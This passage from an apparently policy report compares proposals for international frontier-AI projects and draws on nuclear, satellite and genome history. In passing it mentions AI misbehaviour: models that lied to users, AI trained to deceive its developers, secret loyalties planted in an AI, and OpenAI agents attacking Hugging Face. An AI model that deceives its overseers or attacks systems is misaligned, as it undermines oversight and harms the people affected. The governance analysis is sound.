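EFAI is small by frontier standards. The €800 million from its private partners, spread over five years, is less than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of about 1.08 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the United States in October 2025. EFAI's governments plan to contribute computing time equivalent to 11,400 processors, roughly a hundredth of that number, although those processors may be of a different type. But EFAI also plans to look beyond language models, which fits the memo's advice to try approaches that depend less on size.

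Larger European facilities are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, the five would have about half as many chips as the group counted in the United States for 2025. Europe would own these data centres but depend largely on American suppliers.

China's World AI Cooperation Organisation was signing up founding members in July 2026. Joining it does not by itself give a country a share in a Chinese model or data centre, and the members are not known to have built a frontier model together.

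The table compares the five proposals.

| | Brundage | Petropoulos and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Many countries and companies; legal form open | EU countries and close partners, through a Joint Undertaking | Countries other than the US and China; legal form open | US government, allies and companies | Member countries and companies as shareholders |
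| Who pays | Members, in growing contributions of computing power and staff | EU, member countries and companies; €30–35 billion over three years | Members, in money, computing power, data or staff | US, allies, companies and investors | Shareholders; founders pay in proportion to their shares |
| Who votes | Undecided; wide approval for dangerous steps | Member countries, partly by investment | Founders would set the rules | US decides after consulting partners | Countries by shares; US has 52%, but major decisions need other founders |
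| Who may use the models | Everyone, with tighter limits on stronger models | Everyone at first; vetted companies or hosted access later | Members, with terms for the founders to decide | Partners, with the best access for the US | Members; limited access for non-members that follow the rules |
| Security of weights | State-proof data centres before any scaling up | Stricter tier for sensitive work | Little detail; avoid foreign-owned data centres | Clusters in the US under its security services | Encrypted parts divided among founders |
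| Outside developers | Small ones continue; rules for frontier rivals undecided | Continue | Continue | Newest chips go to the partnership first | Members ban outside frontier training; other countries lose AI trade if they continue it |
| Main intended effect | Merge the leaders and gain time for safety | Share costs and build a European competitor | Share costs and reduce dependence | Merge Western developers and gain a clear lead | Create a temporary monopoly and share some benefits |

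## Would shared development be more stable than rivalry?

No joint project has trained a frontier model, so nobody knows whether one would be safer than competing companies. Predictions rest almost entirely on argument, supported slightly by models of AI races and by companies' past behavior. The arguments also differ across the four tests of stability: accidents, conflict, concentration of power and durability.

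Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) is the most detailed comparison. They compare several Western developers, by which they mostly mean American ones, with a single project, which a government could create by merging the developers or closing all but the leader. If the developers were spread over several countries, no single government could regulate the race among them, so Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more good in that case but also concentrate power more. Their best guess is that a single project would be worse than several, though they are very unsure.

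### Accidents

If a test went badly, a single project could stop without a Western competitor overtaking it. All its members' safety researchers could also work together and share results that companies now keep to themselves.

Having fewer projects might also lower the chance that someone builds a dangerous system. One commenter under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a copy of the essay with readers' replies, compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds good and bad balls. The commenter thinks one bad system could do more harm than a good one could prevent. If, for illustration, each project had an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

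One of the essay's authors replied that one good project among several might protect everyone by finding a reliable way to control advanced AI, or by producing strong evidence that ordinary training creates systems that deceive their developers. They preferred five projects, two of which had solved the problem, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. They expected the advantage of having several projects to last for the next few years, but accepted that it could disappear once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world. The commenter doubted that a company would give its competitors such a valuable solution.

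Both arguments are about the number of projects, but the danger comes from what each project builds. A single project that trains six dangerous models in a row takes the same risk as many times as six projects that train one each. Having a single project reduces the risk only if its leaders use their freedom to stop. Davidson and Hadshar warn that stopping could be politically difficult for a government that had merged its companies to beat China, even if the merger had lengthened its lead.

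A single project would also lose some independent checks. Competitors have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But this pressure works only on faults that customers notice and care about. The commenter later observed that several companies had released models that lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, still used them because they were more capable. The author agreed that this weakened the case for competition a little, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

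If everyone relied on one project's model, a mistake in its training or testing would affect them all, and there would be no separately built model to compare it with. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for a US government project, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them, and separate teams would pursue different approaches to safety.

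These measures would help with some errors, but everyone involved would still work for the same government on the same project. People who receive internal warnings can also misjudge them, as happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Belfield expects a project with several governments to make better decisions than a national one, because members would have to share and discuss evidence and could withdraw if they objected. That seems plausible, but it depends on members having enough access and expertise to question the project's staff.

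### Theft

Merging projects leaves fewer systems to secure, and the merged project could spend more on securing each. In one commenter's invented example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 70%. This assumes that the three projects have different defences and that their models would be equally useful to the thief.

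But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. It might also have more people who could leak secrets than the separate companies had combined. One of the essay's authors gives the example of a government that wants to move faster and replaces three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. The same author expects the US government to be able to provide very strong security for two to five projects, which would remove much of the advantage of merging them.

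Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to try. An international project would also involve more governments, which Forethought's later proposal for one lists as a possible security disadvantage compared with a purely American project.

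### Rivals left outside

Members of a joint project would have less reason to race each other, but they might race harder against everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a successful US national project would probably absorb friendly projects and block adversaries' projects.

Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the lead over China and so leave more time for safety. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Western project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The Western project could also lose time to bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to intensify the race with China, although they accept they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond.

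According to Belfield, a country that expects to lose the race has three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement with the United States, or threaten increasingly serious action, from sanctions and cyberattacks to blockades or military strikes. He thinks an allied project would make an agreement easier. The project would already have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. It could share some of this information with China, along with edited safety assessments, to show that it was not hiding anything.

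This might calm fears of a secret project without calming fears of the public one. Under Belfield's plan, the allies openly seek a clear lead while export controls restrict China's access to chips. Beijing could learn from an accurate progress report that the plan was working.

Belfield nevertheless opposes a joint project with China because AI has military uses and he considers the risk of spying and theft unacceptable. He would instead use the allied project as a site for arms-control inspections. One of the essay's authors thinks the case for merging American and Chinese development is stronger in one respect than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate a race among its own companies but no government can regulate both countries. The same author thinks the two countries are very unlikely to agree to a merger.

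Forethought's plan would offer outsiders some of the benefits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. *AGI and World Government* calls for these assurances to be credible. That is difficult because a project powerful enough to threaten other countries might also be powerful enough to break its promises to them. Another idea, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. Outsiders could then keep developing other kinds of AI, such as forecasting systems, and would have less reason to race. It is uncertain whether developers could reliably separate the dangerous capabilities from the rest.

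### Many owners, one system

An allied project with nine founding owners could still put the most capable AI in one place. Davidson and Hadshar see three dangers in this. The project would have no equally capable competitor with the knowledge and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as giving an AI the secret loyalties described earlier. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of society might have much weaker AI. And it would probably work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could, because those companies would have to share the president's attention.

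Rules could reduce these dangers. They might limit the project to training and testing the basic model, while private companies adapted it and competed to sell it. They might also require the project to publish its capabilities and stay out of politics and the media. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that leaders could change such rules once the project was powerful, whereas a company can't stop customers from leaving if it no longer sells good products.

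Their conclusion also depends on how they weigh different disasters. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to get more time for safety work.

Forethought's 2026 proposal is more favourable to centralisation, partly because it makes a different comparison, between a coalition of democracies and a single democracy. It argues that the coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian because each member fears domination by the others and would demand checks. A single country might elect a would-be dictator, but it is much less likely that most of the coalition would do so at the same time.

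This is a good argument for preferring an international project to one run by the US government alone. It is a weaker argument for preferring an international project to well-regulated private companies, and the proposal lists concentration of power among its main doubts about that comparison. An international project could therefore be better than an American one but worse than several regulated companies.

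The number of projects may matter less than how they are run. Davidson and Hadshar would choose one accountable project over several badly regulated companies, but several well-regulated companies over an unchecked monopoly. In a later reply to a comment, one of them wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Should a member stay or leave?

A joint project lasts only if its members expect to do better by staying than by leaving with what they have learned. A simple example with invented numbers shows what that expectation depends on.

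Suppose a member can secretly use the project's methods to build a more advanced model at home, which would take 12 months. If it finishes unnoticed, it gets a private lead worth 100. If the other members find out first, they stop the work and expel it, and it loses 50. Staying in the project without cheating is worth 0.

If the others have a constant chance of finding out and take 12 months on average, the chance of finishing unnoticed is exp(−12/12), or 37%. The expected gain from the secret work is 0.37 × 100 − 0.63 × 50, or about 5, so the member does slightly better by cheating. Changing the numbers changes the choice:

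| Value of a private lead | Cost of exclusion | Average time to discovery | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Expected gain from cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 12 months | 37% | 5 | Leave |
| 50 | 50 | 12 months | 37% | −13 | Stay |
| 100 | 100 | 12 months | 37% | −26 | Stay |
| 100 | 50 | 6 months | 14% | −30 | Stay |
| 400 | 50 | 6 months | 14% | 11 | Leave |

With a lead worth 100 and a loss of 50 from being excluded, the member stays if the others would discover its work within about 11 months on average. If the lead is worth 400, they would have to discover it within about five and a half months for the member to stay. A project that seemed stable could therefore break up as AI became more valuable, even if its inspectors were as good as before.

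A member's decision to leave also depends on what it has learned from the project. If the project's methods let it finish in 6 months instead of 12, an average discovery time of 6 months would again give it a 37% chance of finishing unnoticed. With a lead worth 100 and a loss of 50 from being excluded, it would leave instead of staying. Sharing more know-how makes a project more useful to its members but also makes it easier for them to leave.

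A member has less reason to stay in the joint project if it suspects the others of cheating. With the original values and an average discovery time of 9 months, cheating has an expected loss of about 10.5, so a member that trusts the others stays. But suppose it would lose 50 if another member secretly got a lead first. If it thinks this is more than about 21% likely, it does better to start its own secret project, assuming its own chances and rewards are unaffected. Katzke and Futerman see the same kind of trust dilemma between states outside any joint project.

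All of this assumes that the others can stop the work once they discover it, perhaps by withholding chips. If they can't, the member with a lead worth 100 loses 50 by being excluded but still gets the lead, so early discovery would do nothing to deter it.

The threat of exclusion would be weakest against the strongest member. In Forethought's plan that is the United States, which would house half of the data centres and already has most of the leading companies. The other members would depend on the plan's shutdown switches and divided weights to restrain it. A small country would lose much more by leaving, and would have little chance of building a leading model alone. The members with the most reason to leave are therefore likely to be those whose departure would do the most damage to the project.

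Including China could make this even harder. One participant in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project* expects members of a global project to tell secret teams at home what they learn, and doubts that governments would always put more effort into the shared project than into their own. Another suggests starting with a few projects and adding members once the arrangement works. That would give members time to build trust, but their cooperation in a small early project would not show whether they would stay once a decisive lead seemed possible.

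Members might also want a legal way to withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could still respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. But in a joint project, four months would give the remaining members little time to respond to a departing partner that already knew their methods.

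### Oversight before construction

Some supporters of binding rules think a "CERN for AI" distracts from getting those rules adopted. They want countries to agree first on what no developer may do, and then to create a body to inspect developers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and sets safety standards. In their view, AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. A new public laboratory that started well behind the leading companies would not make them slow down, and would add another competitor. Merging the leading companies could slow the race, but their heads would probably resist a merger more than they would resist inspections.

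This objection applies best to proposals that leave out the United States, and less well to plans that merge the leaders or prohibit frontier training elsewhere. But those plans would need even more political will than an inspection body would, so they don't avoid the problem the critics describe.

Oversight can also leave several developers in place. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body could approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model, while companies kept building the models. The commenter who proposed the urn argument thinks such extensive regulation amounts to centralisation. One of the authors replied that the difference matters because no project would have sole control of the technology.

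Finke considers an agreement in which the NATO countries and China would limit computing power and relax the limit once some condition was met. One possible condition is the creation of a global AI project, in which case the limit would be relaxed only for the project and everyone else would remain under it. The project could then balance capability work against safety without worrying about competitors.

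The existence of such a project would be easy to verify but would not show that AI had become safe to develop. The members would still have to decide when the project could proceed. They might also hesitate to create an organisation more powerful than any of them. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing. Finke rates the condition low on protecting national sovereignty and on precedent. The paper ultimately recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

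Supporters of building a shared model before agreeing on oversight could reply that countries will accept limits more readily if they get something in return, such as access to that model. But a treaty could offer access to models that companies have already built, so this is not a strong reason to build a new one first.

### Sharing finished models

Public AI services can spread the benefits of a finished model, but they do little to change the race to build the next one. Wide access also allows more misuse, and if criminals had the weights, nobody could withdraw their access.

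Belfield compares licensing model weights to partner countries with supplying fuel from a central uranium plant to power stations. Inspectors would have to check what recipients did with the fuel or the weights. For weights, they would look for unauthorised copies and for further training that added dangerous capabilities. The comparison is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel, whereas a licensee can easily copy a model and keep using the original.

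Wide access could make a joint project less stable, because a member would lose less by leaving if anyone could download the project's finished models. But a country with reliable access to good models may have less reason to build its own.

A stricter kind of sharing could reduce the prize for winning. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts improvements in methods as well as the amount of computation. The requirement would limit the leader's advantage, making second place less disastrous. But it would also put powerful weights in more hands, and each buyer would need security good enough to prevent theft.

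## What happened when earlier technologies were kept secret, raced for or shared?

People who argue about how to develop AI often draw lessons from older technologies. Governments raced in secret to develop some of these, and jointly owned or oversaw others.

### The race for the atomic bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs the following year. At about that time American leaders decided to move from research to building a bomb. German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept their scientists on a small reactor programme, but neither side knew what the other had decided.

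British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American effort (the Manhattan Project), replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some reports remained unexplained. That November, the scientific head of an Allied team searching captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Americans continued and used their bombs against Japan, which had only a modest atomic research programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory when it became clear there was no race with Germany.

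Groves had good reason for caution, since missing a real German bomb would have been a disaster. But this caution allowed the race to start on weak evidence of a German rival and continue despite much better evidence that Germany had dropped out.

The secrecy meant to hide the American atomic bomb project from Germany also hid it from most of Congress. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, told President Roosevelt in late 1942 that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Bush also doubted that any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He estimated the cost at $400 million, but it came to about $2 billion. Senator Harry Truman tried for years to audit the project before he became vice-president. But Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official,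 wrote that he and others had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee in secret sessions, and that members of Congress had also heard a good deal about it from constituents.

The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet spies got inside, but no German or Japanese spies did. The US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995) dates Moscow's first knowledge of the plans to September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project. A Soviet physicist also noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

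Most of the spies were volunteers who sympathised with communism. Three spies at Los Alamos have long been publicly known, and Klehr and Haynes investigate a fourth in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Groves later argued that his security staff had concentrated more on preventing leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal employees.

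The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, nearly identical in design to an American one, on 29 August 1949. OSTI estimates that spying saved at least 12 to 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because the Soviets checked the stolen information so laboriously. They also had a legal source in the Smyth Report, an official account of the American bomb project that the United States published in August 1945. Even a small gain may have mattered, because Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly in the belief that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

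AI companies also depend on employees who could pass secrets to a rival, though money or nationalism would be a more likely motive today than communism. Stolen secrets could be more useful in AI. Soviet scientists with the American bomb design still had to produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. AI companies also cannot hide that their technology works, because they sell it.

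### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production of the missiles had begun. Americans had little means of checking this, because foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union and, for most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programme.

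*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, describes how widely the American estimates differed in 1960. The later figures below come from declassified records, including *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a September 1961 memo, both published by the US State Department. The last row is from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

| Estimate | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers in 1961 |
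|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Number actually deployed | 4 |

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, because it would receive much of the money for new American missiles. Politicians had motives too. John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend before the 1960 presidential election, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union.

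In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. But finding no missiles in one region did not prove there were none elsewhere, the same difficulty Groves had faced with Germany. Analysts became confident only in the summer of 1961, when satellites had photographed many more of the suspected sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

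American secrecy may have kept the myth alive. The National Park Service notes that the Eisenhower administration could not rebut Kennedy's claims without revealing what its spy planes could do. But officials had less proof than this implies. Bird and Bird report that the U-2 photographs never settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed.

Better information corrected the estimate but did not end the arms race. Kennedy went ahead with the Minuteman missile, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the missile gap a harmful myth in a conversation recorded in JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Soviet Union had 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the US State Department. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had by then started to underestimate Soviet deployments,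 and did so for far longer than it had overestimated them. Secrecy can therefore lead a rival to underreact as well as overreact.

Photographs show roughly what a launch site can do, but they show the size of a data centre without showing how capable the models inside are.

### Cheating under a treaty

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons more successfully. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them but does not provide for routine inspections. It then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes also worked on vaccines and drugs.

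In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat and confiscated hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also violating the ban on biological weapons, until he visited their old weapons sites in 1991.

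Biological research resembles AI in that the same laboratory can do both harmless and dangerous work, but it needs much less equipment. As long as training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, a government would find it harder to hide the project's existence than its purpose.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how hidden weapons programmes can lead to war. In the model, a state can invest in a weapon that would greatly change the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of an attack deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United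 States justified by weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

Their result gives only limited support for openness between AI rivals. Peace in the model depends on a credible threat to attack, and the United States could threaten Iraq far more easily than it could threaten China.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit their arms. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Rivals sometimes accept the risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they opened their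 nuclear test sites to each other for an experiment.

### The offer to share control of the bomb

In March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, expressed doubt that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because a country that could make fuel for power could soon make material for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant able to produce such material. Countries could do safer work under licence. If a country started mining uranium or seized a plant, that act alone would warn everyone else.

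Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It got no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

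Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame its terms, which required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge. Others think no terms would have worked, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and would not have let foreigners inspect it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that the exposure of the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a Soviet spy in 1946 may also have made international control less likely.

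Nobody offered Stalin better terms, so we cannot know whether he would have refused them. But the dispute over who should give something up first would recur in any AI plan that lets the leader keep its advantage until the other members comply. An AI authority could perhaps control advanced chips, as the authority proposed in 1946 could have controlled uranium. But it could not take back models that people had already copied, which would make the dispute harder to resolve.

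### Civilian help in return for restraint

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they could get help with civilian nuclear power.

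According to *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), about 40 countries can develop nuclear weapons and nine have done so. They think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason why Egypt and Ukraine went without weapons, but they acknowledge other causes, such as the protection some countries get from nuclear-armed allies. The low total therefore doesn't show how much of the restraint came from offering civilian help.

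The bargain also failed to stop some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. India never signed the treaty, and its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq signed, but inspectors discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 war. North Korea joined, then withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who helped Pakistan get the bomb, had taken designs for uranium centrifuges in the 1970s from a Dutch contractor working for Urenco, a company set up jointly by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

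Stafford and Trager use a formal model to ask whether a similar bargain could slow an AI race. The leader would share some discoveries, and the laggard would give up the most dangerous research. This can work where paying the laggard to stay out would fail, because the laggard would expect the payments to stop once the leader was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In some conditions it holds even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

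AI makes such a bargain harder to keep. A country that stops building a bomb before it is finished gives up nothing it can already use, whereas each advance in AI is useful and profitable. The leader also needs something to share that isn't itself dangerous. A nuclear power station is at least a different object from a bomb, but commercial AI is hard to tell apart from dangerous AI.

### CERN and Intelsat

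CERN avoided most of these problems because its members wanted to share basic science. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional research laboratories at a UNESCO conference in June 1950, and CERN's convention came into force in September 1954 with twelve founding countries. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Seifert, a blogger, thinks the United States supported CERN partly to bring West Germany back into European science and partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He calls his own account close to propaganda and admits that much of it is inference, so his claims about American motives need better evidence.

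A CERN member that secretly built its own particle accelerator would have gained no military advantage and had very little to sell. In the earlier example of a member deciding whether to cheat, the value of a private lead would have been close to zero. So although CERN has lasted for more than 70 years, its members have not faced the temptation to cheat that members of a joint AI project would face.

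Intelsat is a closer comparison, because communications satellites were expected to make money and win political influence. The United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built a system alone. According to Forethought, it chose an international one largely to gain influence in developing countries and win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory.

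Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. Major decisions needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

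Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and, after a transition period, ended the American company COMSAT's control of management. Fibre-optic cables and domestic and regional satellite systems later competed with Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

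The United States thus shared control of a valuable technology it dominated, under little pressure from its partners, and later gave up its majority as it had expected to. But it risked much less than it would with advanced AI. The military had its own satellites, so losing an Intelsat vote did not weaken American defences. European governments had considered building a rival system and found that they lacked the technology, which made American terms easier to accept.

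Intelsat's members also renegotiated at an easier time, when satellites were becoming an ordinary business. Under Forethought's AI plan, the renegotiation could come just after AGI is developed, when control of the project might be worth more than ever. Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions, and some later launched competing regional systems, though it is unclear how much the inventions helped them. A member that left an AI project with its methods could do far more damage than Intelsat's members could by competing for telephone traffic.

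### Sharing and racing at once

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990 with public and charitable money. In 1996 its leaders agreed to put new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, so that anyone, including competitors, could use them. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to finish first and sell access to its data. The public laboratories sped up in response. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule.

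Publishing the data helped the newcomer, Celera, which used the public sequences in its own draft. It prevented a private monopoly, though not a race. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2013) compared genes that were always public with genes that Celera had sequenced first and protected. She found that Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

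Open-weight and closed AI developers compete much as the teams in the genome race did, each learning from the other. The genome race was much safer, because researchers could publish a hurried draft and correct it later, whereas nobody can recall model weights after their release.

### How much the cases can support

| Case | Hidden or shared | Result | Similarity to AI | Difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
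| Manhattan Project | Hidden from enemies, the Soviet Union and most of Congress | Soviet spies got in; work continued after the German threat had faded | Fear of an unseen rival | Designs were useless without bomb material |
| Missile gap | Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had | US overestimated them and sped up its own programmes | Boasts that are hard to check | Satellites could count the weapons |
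| Soviet biological weapons | Hidden behind a treaty without routine inspections | Large secret programme and a fatal accident | Same work can be harmless or dangerous | Needed no giant facilities |
| Baruch Plan | US offered international control | No agreement | Leader and laggard disagree over who moves first | Uranium cannot be copied |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian help for inspected restraint | Nine nuclear powers; some cheating | Sharing as a reward for restraint | Civilian and military uses are easier to separate |
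| CERN | Basic science shared among members and published | Lasted | Very expensive equipment | No weapon and little to sell |
| Intelsat | Satellites owned jointly, with the US dominant | Global system, then privatised | Profitable and strategic | Military systems stayed separate |
| Human Genome Project | Data shared with everyone, including a rival | Faster finish and no private monopoly | Open and closed developers compete | Errors were not dangerous |

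These cases are not a random sample. Historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out, so the record probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. People also remember CERN and Intelsat because they worked, while shared projects that collapsed early attract fewer books and imitators. The theories of Debs and Monteiro and of Coe and Vaynman help explain the cases, but they do not establish how often secrecy leads to war.

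The best-supported lesson is that a country can greatly overestimate a rival it cannot see, and that learning the truth may not end its build-up. American officials made this mistake twice, and the American build-up continued both times after they learned the truth. The evidence that countries can share a decisive technology is much weaker. CERN's members had no military advantage to give up, and Intelsat's members did not share their military satellites. The Baruch Plan is the only case here in which the leading country offered to put a weapon that could decide wars under common control, and the two main rivals could not agree on who should go first.

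## Can AI development be made visible without giving the technology away?

Governments could count Soviet missiles in satellite images, but such images cannot show whether a data centre is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Governments therefore need other evidence of what their rivals are building, and developers can supply some of it without handing over their weights or methods.

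| Arrangement | Who learns something | What they learn | What stays protected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety reports | Everyone, including rivals | Risks, test results and safeguards, as the developer describes them | Weights, methods, dangerous details of tests | Binding in California |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Officials | Serious incidents and risk assessments | The same, plus the reports themselves | Binding in the EU and California |
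| Evaluators inside laboratories | A few outsiders, then readers of their reports | How internal models behave and how staff oversee them | Customer data, model architecture, whatever the company may redact | Voluntary; under way at Anthropic, pilots agreed at OpenAI |
| Incident alerts between governments | A rival government | That something went wrong, and perhaps why | Nearly everything about the model | Agreed by the US and China; not known to be operating |
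| Verification of computing use | Inspectors, possibly from a rival country | How many chips a developer has and what they are doing | Weights, data and methods, if the tools work | No agreement; some methods usable |

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. Most of that report can stay confidential.

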